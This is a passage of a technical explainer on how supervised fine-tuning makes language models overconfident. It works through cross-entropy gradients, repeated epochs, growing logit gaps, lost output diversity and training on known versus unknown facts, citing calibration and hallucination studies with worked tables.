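SFT reduced ECE by almost 80%. The change is clearest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Xie and colleagues split the answers into ten groups by confidence. Before further training, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence of 1.000, but their accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After SFT, average confidence ranged from 0.61 in the lowest group to 0.99 in the highest, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 99%.

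Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO harm calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is already close to 100%. The experiment provides stronger evidence that SFT can reduce a model's overconfidence than that GRPO and DPO worsen calibration.

These two comparisons are the strongest evidence against blaming SFT itself. If cross-entropy training on example answers inevitably caused overconfidence, SFT could not have lowered ECE to 0.034. But conditions were favourable in both comparisons. According to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full* model card, the SFT version of Mistral trained for one epoch on about 200,000 dialogues. It had memorised hardly any of them, judging by its loss, which was 0.908 on the training data and 0.935 on held-out data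 (typical token probabilities of about 40% and 39%).

Xie and colleagues trained the model on 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, or about one and a half passes through the data. They trained and tested it on the same seven tasks. Some training examples also included an answer and a question about whether it was correct, which directly trains one of their confidence measures.

Results differ under less favourable conditions. In Huang and colleagues' runs with a Mistral 7B base model, for example, ECE was highest after training on Alpaca. They measured letter probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples, so the two results don't contradict each other. The two results suggest that we should look for the cause in how developers apply SFT as well as in the loss function.

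### Why the first pass is special

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, explains why the number of passes over the training data matters. We want to minimise the true loss, which is the average loss over every example the task could produce. We can't compute this average, but we can compute the loss on a batch of fresh examples. This gives an unbiased estimate of the true loss: a batch may be easier or harder than usual, but the errors cancel out over many batches. Training on fresh examples with small enough steps therefore reduces the true loss until it reaches a local minimum.

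This works on the first pass because the examples in the batch have not yet influenced the model's weights. On a second pass, the model may give the right answer because it has already trained on the same example, so the loss on the batch tends to be lower than the loss on new examples. Further training can keep reducing the training loss while the loss on new examples stays flat or rises.

Aitchison also writes that each input in a finite training set usually appears with just one answer, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. At that point, the model has no uncertainty left about the training examples, even where the task is truly uncertain.

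Training for a single epoch was once unusual. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, lists early language models trained for many epochs, such as BERT (40) and the first GPT (100). In one experiment, a small model that saw only fresh text needed less than a third as many training steps to match the best held-out loss of a model that made ten passes over a smaller dataset. The single-epoch runs showed no overfitting. Komatsuzaki measured loss and not calibration, but the theory links the two.

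Aitchison's argument shows that a single pass shouldn't make overfitting worse, but a model that starts out overfitted may stay that way. The argument also doesn't show that a second pass is always harmful. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that people who train language models usually watch the loss on held-out data and stop before it rises. People who train image classifiers often watch the error rate and continue while the held-out loss gets worse, which may be why some image classifiers are severely overconfident. A model can therefore train for several epochs and still be well calibrated if training stops in time.

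The argument fits Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant run, where calibration on MMLU got worse only after the first epoch.

### An example with coin flips

Suppose we invent 1,000 people and flip a coin to decide whether each was born in spring or autumn. We then fine-tune a model on one question and answer per person.

On the first pass, every name is new and gives no information about the season, so the best prediction is 50% for each season, with a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Any confidence above 50% raises the average loss. For example, a model that gave spring 60% every time would have an average loss of 0.71.

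The second pass repeats the same 1,000 names with the same answers, so the model can reduce its loss by memorising them. Once it gives each person's season a probability of 99%, the training loss is only 0.01. That is much lower than the loss from the even guess, which was the best possible prediction on the first pass.

What happens with people the model hasn't seen depends on whether its high confidence carries over to them:

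| People | Confidence | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, first pass | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Training set, after memorisation | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |
| New people, if the model still guesses evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| New people, if high confidence carries over | 99% | 50% | 2.31 |

The last figure is the average of 0.01 for a right guess and 4.61 for a wrong one. Memorisation makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could memorise all 1,000 people and still give 50% for an unfamiliar name. But no unfamiliar names appear after the first pass, so the training loss no longer penalises high confidence about them.

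Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with real training in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each attribute value is, with no information about individuals. This baseline corresponds to 0.69 in the coin-flip example.

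The model first matched the baseline and stayed there for a while. It then began to learn facts about individuals, and soon afterwards its loss on 16,000 people it had never seen rose above the baseline because it was making confident, wrong predictions about them. But it was less confident about these people than about the ones in its training data, so it retained some uncertainty. Real models probably fall between the last two rows of the table.

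No biography appeared twice in this experiment, but the same facts were repeated many times in different wordings, so counting epochs can miss repetition that matters. The result is consistent with Aitchison's guarantee, which covers only the distribution that the training examples come from. Each biography was a new sample from a distribution that included the 64,000 training people but not the other 16,000.

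### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning differs from pretraining in at least four ways that weaken the theory's conditions.

The fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, which breaks the second condition because a low training loss no longer guarantees a low loss on new questions. Błasiok and colleagues use the same point to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were less well calibrated than models trained on huge ones. A small dataset also makes calibration errors hard to detect. If a model is 70% sure of its answers on only 100 training questions and its true accuracy is 60%, its accuracy on those 100 will usually fall between 50% and 70%, so the evidence for lowering its confidence may be too weak to have much effect.

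Training for several epochs breaks the second condition more severely. From the second pass onwards, the weights already depend on the examples, so the training loss underestimates the loss on new examples. The two problems tend to occur together, because developers with little data have more reason to reuse it.

Most fine-tuning datasets also give only one answer per question. Cross-entropy is still proper, but it now trains the model towards the dataset's probabilities, which give that answer 100%, rather than the true ones. This too undermines the second condition. It does little harm on the first pass, because the model can still learn from the whole group in the coin-flip example that the odds are even, although each person has only one recorded season. The problem arises when the model sees the same question-answer pairs again and can memorise them. In pretraining text, a disputed question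 may appear many times with different answers, so memorising one of them would not minimise the loss.

Finally, the test questions are often unlike the fine-tuning data, which breaks the third condition. A model may train on chat responses and then face multiple-choice exams. Training for a single epoch doesn't solve this, because fresh chat examples give an unbiased estimate of the loss on chat, not on exams. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't test it. The paper cites theoretical work in which a model stays accurate and calibrated on unfamiliar data more easily when its internal features are diverse, and other studies in which fine-tuning made those features less diverse. This would explain why SFT can harm calibration beyond its own training data.

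SFT still meets the first condition because its loss is a proper scoring rule, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not. SFT can break the fourth condition if it teaches a model to write out long reasoning before answering.

The theory doesn't predict the direction of the error when these conditions fail. For example, the base models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident. To explain why SFT so often leads to overconfidence, we also need to know how the loss keeps widening the gaps between logits after the model gets its training answers right.

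## How does the training loss push confidence up after accuracy stops rising?

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model gives the training answer a probability of 1. A model that already ranks that answer first can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between that answer's logit and the others, which makes it more confident. Its confidence can also rise on new questions, including those it answers incorrectly.

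### The gradient of cross-entropy

Training changes the network's weights, but it is easier to see the effect on confidence if we pretend that it changes the logits directly. Let z_i be the logit of token i, and let y be the correct token. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives:

L = −z_y + ln(sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j))

The gradient shows how fast the loss changes as each logit changes. Differentiating the second term with respect to z_i gives exp(z_i) divided by the sum, which is just p_i, the softmax probability of token i. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. This gives:

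gradient for logit i = p_i − t_i

Here t_i is the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token.

Each training step moves the logits against the gradient. In the softmax example, the three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is correct, the gradient is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the step raises the first logit and lowers the other two, even though the first token was already the most likely. The gradient would be zero only if the first token had a probability of exactly 1, which softmax can't produce from finite logits.

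Cross-entropy stops pushing confidence up before it reaches 1 if the training data contain different answers to the same question. If 70% of the examples say "yes" and 30% say "no", the average target for "yes" is 0.7 and the average gradient is p − 0.7, where p is the model's probability for "yes". The gradient is zero at p = 0.7, so the push stops there. Most fine-tuning datasets give only one answer per question, so cross-entropy keeps pushing confidence toward 1.

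### An example with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the training answer is A. Let z be the logit of A minus the logit of B, so that the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient is p − 1 for A's logit and 1 − p for B's. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.5, then A's logit rises by half of 1 − p and B's falls by the same amount:

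new z = z + (1 − p)

The model starts with no preference, so z = 0 and p = 0.5. The first step adds 0.5 to the gap, the second adds 0.38, and so on:

| Steps | Logit gap | Confidence in A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
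| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

After one step, the model gives A the highest probability, so the other 999 steps can't improve its accuracy on this question and change only its confidence.

The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly. When p is close to 1, 1 − p is approximately e^−z, so each step adds about e^−z to z, and e^z grows by about 1 per step. After t steps, e^z is roughly t, and z is roughly ln t. Taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the gap, as the last rows of the table show.

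*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version of this result for linear classifiers, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. When some choice of weights classifies the training data perfectly, no finite weights minimize the loss. Over t steps of gradient descent, the size of the weights grows like ln t and the training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction of the weights, which determines the top-ranked answer, converges.

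The full theorem covers only linear models and a few special cases of deep networks, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, can settle on a different direction. But the loss has no finite minimum because of its form and the data, so changing the optimiser doesn't create one.

### What this does to new questions

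The same gradient explains why cross-entropy can lead to good calibration in pretraining and to overconfidence in fine-tuning. Suppose a model answers a group of two-option questions with confidence c, and a share a of its answers are right. With the step size from the example, training on a question it got right widens the gap by 1 − c, and training on one it got wrong narrows the gap by c. The average change is:

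a(1 − c) − (1 − a)c = a − c

The average push on confidence is a − c, where a is the model's accuracy on the training examples and c is its confidence. On questions the model hasn't seen before, a is its real accuracy, so the push is zero when confidence equals accuracy and lowers confidence when the model is overconfident. On repeated examples, a may be close to 100% by the second or third epoch. The push is then about 1 − c, which is positive whenever confidence is below 100%.

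This also helps explain how SFT made a model less overconfident in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The model was far too confident at the start, so a − c was negative.

Now suppose that accuracy on new questions stays at 70% while confidence rises. The average loss on those questions is:

| Confidence | Loss on a right answer | Loss on a wrong answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
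| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Raising the model's confidence from 95% to 99% lowers the loss on each right answer by 0.04 and raises it on each wrong answer by 1.61. By this stage the model gets almost every training question right, so the training loss falls while the loss rises on new questions, where it makes more mistakes.

The loss on a confident wrong answer nearly equals the logit gap, so the average loss here is about 0.3 times the gap. If the gap on new questions grows like ln t, the average loss on those questions does too. Soudry and colleagues prove this for their linear classifiers, provided that the classifier that training converges towards misclassifies at least one held-out example.

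### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first documented this pattern in image classifiers. Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, for far longer than usual:

| Epochs | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
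| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The last 2,000 epochs barely changed the held-out error, but the held-out loss rose by 17%. Soudry and colleagues don't take the rising loss to mean that the model is getting worse. They recommend using the held-out error to decide when to stop training, because accuracy can keep improving slowly. This is good advice for someone who needs only the model's top answer, but it lets overconfidence grow unnoticed.

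Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, connected the rising loss to calibration. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had gained accuracy at the expense of well-calibrated probabilities. They argued that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

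Two of their other findings fit this explanation, although they say they can't claim causality. Calibration improved with more weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and so limits the logits, and it kept improving as weight decay increased past the point where accuracy peaked. Deeper and wider networks, which can fit the training set more closely, were worse calibrated. In the language models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, however, the larger model in each family became less overconfident than the smaller one.

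Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and examined correctly and incorrectly classified test images separately. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The predicted distributions became more concentrated for both groups, so the network's confidence increased even when its predictions were wrong. The table for 70% accuracy shows the same pattern.

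Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that confidence keeps rising because the network's weights grow. A network computes its logits by multiplying its internal features by the weights of its last layer, so doubling those weights doubles every logit on every input, including inputs outside the training set. As in the softmax example, this makes the network more confident without changing its answers. They compared cross-entropy with focal loss, an altered loss that pushes less on examples the network already gets right with high confidence. Between epochs 150 and 250, as calibration worsened, the last-layer weights of the cross-entropy network grew larger than those of the focal-loss networks.

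Stopping training early helped only partly, because accuracy and calibration were best at different epochs. Choosing the cross-entropy network from the epoch with the best calibration on held-out images improved its calibration on the test images but significantly increased its test error.

Language models usually go through a fine-tuning dataset a few times, not hundreds. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern over three epochs, with accuracy staying roughly stable while calibration got worse. Their results fit the account from image classifiers, though accuracy and ECE alone can't show that growing logit gaps were the cause.

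### How training on one question changes answers to others

So far, we have treated each question as if it had its own logits. In a real model, all questions share the same weights, so a step that changes the answer to one question also changes the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for this effect. Suppose a model takes one small training step on question u, and we want to know how its log-probabilities change on another question, o:

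change in log-probabilities on o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

The symbol η is the learning rate, and the approximation leaves out terms of order η². The other three factors each have a simple role:

- G(u) is the gradient from before, the predicted probabilities on the training question minus the target. It sets the direction and strength of the push.
- K(o, u) measures how similar the two questions are to the model. It compares how the logits on each question respond to small changes in the weights. If they depend on the weights in unrelated ways, K is close to zero and little carries over.
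- A(o) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities on the second question. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

In a simplified example, K is a single number, 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on a training question whose answer is "yes", so G is −0.4 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". On the second question, the update raises the logit of "yes" by 0.2 and lowers the logit of "no" by 0.2. If "yes" had a probability of 0.70 on that question before the update, the weighted average change is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, which takes its probability to about 0.78.

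This calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the second question, so the same change improves the model if that answer is "yes" and makes it more confident in a mistake if it is "no".

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a thesis that gives a fuller account of this work, shows the role of similarity with an experiment on handwritten digits. Training the network for one step on a "4" also raised the probability of "4" when the input was a "9", which has a similar shape, but had almost no effect when the input was a "0".

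Ren and Sutherland then applied the method to SFT. They fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts paired with preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of those prompts. The probability of the training response rose throughout. Rephrased versions of it became more likely at first and then less likely, while ungrammatical text became steadily less likely.

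The formula explains this rise and fall. Early in training, the gradient on the training response is large and also raises the probability of similar responses. As the model approaches certainty about the training response, this effect shrinks, and the downward pressure on all other responses outweighs it. Later training can therefore make the model more confident in one wording while lowering the probability of others that mean the same thing. This would raise token-level confidence without necessarily changing how often sampled answers agree in meaning.

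Ren and Sutherland also tracked how likely the model was to answer one training question with the response to another. These mismatched responses should not become more likely, but their probability rose throughout training, more slowly than that of the right response. The researchers suggest that this may be why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations, in which a model answers question A with facts or phrases from its answer to question B. They present this as a hypothesis, since a rising probability doesn't show that the model produces such answers.

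The formula implies that, on questions outside the training set, fine-tuning raises the model's confidence in the answers to similar training questions. Overconfidence should be worst when a new question resembles the training questions but has a different answer. If similar training questions have varied answers, their effects partly cancel out. The formula also implies that most of this effect on new questions happens early in training, because G shrinks as the model's confidence in its training answers rises. Overconfidence is not inevitable, since the transferred answer may be right.

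Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spillover for refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The smallest model's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training.

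Lu and colleagues estimated K for the first token of the response and found that harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were highly similar throughout fine-tuning. To separate the model's internal features for the two kinds of prompt, they added a training stage before SFT. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless prompts after SFT but still refused harmful ones, which supports the idea that similarity causes the spillover. Refusal is a style of response, not a fact, so the study doesn't show that confidence in false statements spreads in the same way.

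### Why outputs become less varied

Many prompts have several good answers. If the training data contain only one of them, minimizing the loss lowers the probability of the others, just as it does for bad answers.

In 2024, Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, described this as a flow of logits. In each step, every other token loses an amount proportional to its current probability, and the training token gains the total. Their example is the sentence "I like coffee", where "tea" would also make sense. Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.4, "water" 0.3, "coffee" 0.2 and "juice" 0.1, and the training text says "coffee". With a learning rate of 1, one step has this effect:

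| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.26 |
| water | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.22 |
| coffee | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.43 |
| juice | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The logit of "tea" falls the most because the model gave it the highest probability. Further steps on the same example would keep raising the probability of "coffee" until it was close to 1.

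Li and colleagues proposed an altered loss, GEM, based on the idea of no longer moving probability to the training token once it is the most likely one. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and took many samples per prompt, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points on chat tasks and 8 points on coding tasks. These gains suggest that ordinary SFT loses some useful answers.

Later work tested how general the loss of variety is. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca. They measured overlap in words and phrases among responses to the same prompt with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when responses are more alike. A language model graded the quality of the responses from 0 to 5. The averages over the six models were:

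| Task | Self-BLEU before SFT | Self-BLEU after SFT | Quality before SFT | Quality after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing short stories | 13.9 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Following short instructions | 16.1 | 43.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Responses became more alike in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen3 8B on short stories, where Self-BLEU fell slightly from 24.9 to 22.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the exception to that model's earlier post-training. Three of the other models had only been pretrained, so SFT alone must have reduced their variety.

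Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes: fine-tuning ignores rare patterns in its own dataset, and it erases some of what the model learned in pretraining. They report that focal loss, which gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens, and GEM, which aims to limit forgetting, both preserved more variety than cross-entropy. However, both losses also put less pressure on the model to raise its confidence in tokens it already predicts well. The results would look much the same if growing logit gaps were the main cause, so they don't show which explanation is right.

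Less variety in a model's answers can make it less useful even when its average accuracy stays the same. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared cross-entropy with their own diversity-preserving loss in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, using Minerva, a set of difficult maths and science problems. The average success rate was about 15% with both losses, but the share of problems solved in at least one attempt was 30.9% with cross-entropy and 38.6% with the new loss.

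Losing variety makes a model overconfident when it used to give different answers, only some of them right, and fine-tuning makes it settle on one without making that answer more likely to be right. A model that always continues a story the same way isn't overconfident, because no single continuation is correct. Repeating one wording of a correct answer doesn't make a model overconfident about the answer's meaning either.

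### When is a sharper distribution overconfident?

A distribution becomes sharper when more of its probability falls on fewer answers. This is harmless if accuracy rises by the same amount. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, and training raises its confidence to 90%. The effect depends on what happens to its accuracy:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average loss |
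|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.67 |
| Accuracy keeps up | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.33 |
| Accuracy rises by less | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.54 |
| Accuracy doesn't change | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.98 |

In the third row, the model has become overconfident, but its average loss is still lower than before fine-tuning. So fine-tuning can improve a model overall and still leave its confidence in need of correction. The last row is the case to worry about, and training is more likely to produce it when accuracy has little room to rise, as with facts the model could already answer.

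The usual measure of sharpness is entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, argue that SFT makes models overconfident and causes entropy to collapse, which leaves later reinforcement learning with fewer solutions to explore. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B for three epochs on 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, entropy fell quickly.

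Yet in their results, the model was less sharp after ordinary SFT than before it. Average entropy rose from 0.15 to 0.31, while average accuracy on the maths tests rose from 21.2% to 48.5%. One possible reason for the higher entropy is that DeepSeek-R1's long solutions often include discussion of alternatives, so the fine-tuned model reaches more points where several next words are reasonable. Entropy could then rise when the model first learns this style and fall as it fits the particular solutions.

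More entropy didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Rewarding entropy during SFT raised it to 0.36, but accuracy fell to 48.1%. GEM had the highest entropy, 0.66, and an accuracy of 49.3%, while Wang and colleagues' method reached 51.0% with an entropy of 0.43.

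## Does it matter whether the model already knew the training facts?

It does, but known and unknown facts seem to cause different problems. Training on facts a model already knows can make it overconfident. Training on unknown facts can keep its confidence closer to its accuracy, but it can also make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. These findings come from different tasks and different lengths of training, so they may not conflict.

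### How to tell what a model knows

Researchers infer what a model knows from its answers. Most of the experiments here use SliCK, a method that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they record the greedy answer, which always takes the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. Each question therefore gets 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers, which place it in one of four categories:

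| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of their dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
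| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues count the first three categories as known. The training answers are correct in every category, so the labels describe what the model knows, not whether the facts are true. After fine-tuning on other facts, their models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which supports the Unknown label.

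### Known facts and rising confidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used SliCK to study calibration. They fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama 3 8B with LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. They counted only HighlyKnown questions as known, compared them with Unknown ones, and left out the two categories in between.

The experiment used six training sets, with unknown and known questions in ratios of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. The sets were the same size, so differences between the resulting models can't come from the amount of data. Confidence was the probability the model gave its first output token, which on these questions is the letter of its answer.

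Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Even the change from 5:0 to 4:1 raised ECE. Accuracy showed no clear pattern across the six sets. The calibration trend also appeared on two question sets the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge (science exams) and MathQA (maths problems).

When the model trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, which opened a gap between the two. Accuracy and confidence rose together and stayed close when it trained only on unknown questions.

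Training on unknown questions also made the model's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. At step 600, AUROC was 0.85 after training on unknown questions and 0.77 after training on known ones. The model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% even when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated these runs with three random seeds, and the average confidences at step 600 had standard deviations below two percentage points.

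Wang and colleagues found the effect on calibration in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. They also found it on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing the answer options so that the model had to write the answer itself.

Deleting the known questions from the training data, the remedy these results suggest, didn't reliably improve calibration when Wang and colleagues tried it. Deleting 25% of the known data improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA, although accuracy rose as they deleted more. They suggest that the right amount to delete depends on the dataset. The six mixtures were equal in size, but deletion shrinks the training set, which could itself harm calibration. Wang and colleagues therefore developed CogCalib, which keeps the known data but restrains the model's confidence on it.

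### Is the cause knowledge or difficulty?

Wang and colleagues offer what they call an intuitive explanation. The model's predictions already fit the known questions, so training on them quickly makes it overconfident. Training on unknown questions makes the model change how it chooses between answers, so its accuracy can rise along with its confidence.

This fits the earlier result that the average push on confidence is a − c, where a is accuracy on the training examples and c is confidence. Suppose the model starts with 80% confidence on both known and unknown questions. Its accuracy on known questions is already about 100%, so the push is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. Its accuracy on unknown questions is about 0%, so the push is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Training on unknown questions should therefore lower confidence at first, and raise it only once the model has learned many of the answers.

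However, the same calculation applies to any question the model gets wrong, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues describe OpenBookQA as a test of commonsense reasoning, so a model may miss a question because it reasoned badly rather than because it lacked a fact, and the "unknown" questions may simply be harder.

The multiple-choice format makes this problem worse. A model guessing evenly among four options would pick the right one in about 40 of 160 samples. At the sampling temperature SliCK uses, even a model that gave the right option a probability of 10% and a wrong one 90% would pick the right option about twice on average. A four-option question is therefore likely to count as Unknown only if the model strongly prefers a wrong option. Training on such questions corrects confident mistakes, which is a direct way to reduce overconfidence. On open-ended questions, however, a model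 can miss the answer 160 times just because there are so many possible answers.

Some evidence from prompting fits the idea that difficulty matters. *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (2023) studied how to choose the worked examples in a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Easy examples tended to produce overconfident predictions. On two text classification tasks, hard examples reduced ECE from 0.20–0.30 to about 0.10. But "easy" meant that the model was already very confident about the example, so this experiment doesn't separate difficulty from prior knowledge either.

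Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *Learning or Self-aligning?* by keeping the questions the same and changing only whether the training answers matched the model's own. They collected multiple-choice questions that a base model answered wrongly, then trained one copy on the correct answers and another on the model's wrong answers. They report that training only on answers the model already gave can make its distribution sharper than the base model's.

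They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For Llama 2 7B, the divergence from the base model was 0.93 after training on the model's own answers and 0.51 after training on the correct ones. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.68 and 0.34. For Mistral 7B, the two were similar, at 0.34 and 0.37. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, because the questions were equally hard in both cases. The support is indirect because KL divergence doesn't show whether a model became more or less confident, and Ren and colleagues did not measure calibration.

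Training on unfamiliar questions may also teach a model how to respond to other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU with correct answers spread evenly over the letters A to D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. When the researchers changed the training data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, the probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 50% for each of those two letters.

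When a model can't yet answer a training question, it can reduce its loss by spreading probability over the possible answers, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess". For example, if each of four letters is right a quarter of the time, giving each one 25% has a loss of 1.39, while giving one letter 97% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 3.46. Training only on questions the model can already answer doesn't encourage this caution, which would explain why the model stays confident when it is wrong.

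Wang and colleagues have good evidence that training on questions a model already answers reliably makes it overconfident sooner. They have not shown whether this happens because the model knows the facts or because the questions are easy. Researchers could settle this by inventing facts, teaching the model a random half of them before fine-tuning, and then measuring calibration. The known and unknown facts would then be equally hard.

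### Unknown facts and hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues studied accuracy instead of calibration. They fine-tuned a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on about 6,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts. The model wrote each answer with no options to choose from. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

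The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. The researchers also trained for 50 epochs, by which point the model had learned the whole training set. They used training sets made from a single category to compare the two stopping points:

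| Training facts | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last row shows the harm most clearly. At its best epoch, the model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly. After 50 epochs, it answered only 55.8% correctly, even though the model had reliably answered such questions before fine-tuning.

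Mixed training sets gave a similar result. Removing the unknown facts from a mixture made almost no difference if training stopped at the best epoch, but it prevented a large loss of accuracy after 50 epochs. The damage therefore comes from learning the unknown facts, and merely including them in the training set does little harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear model:

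test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

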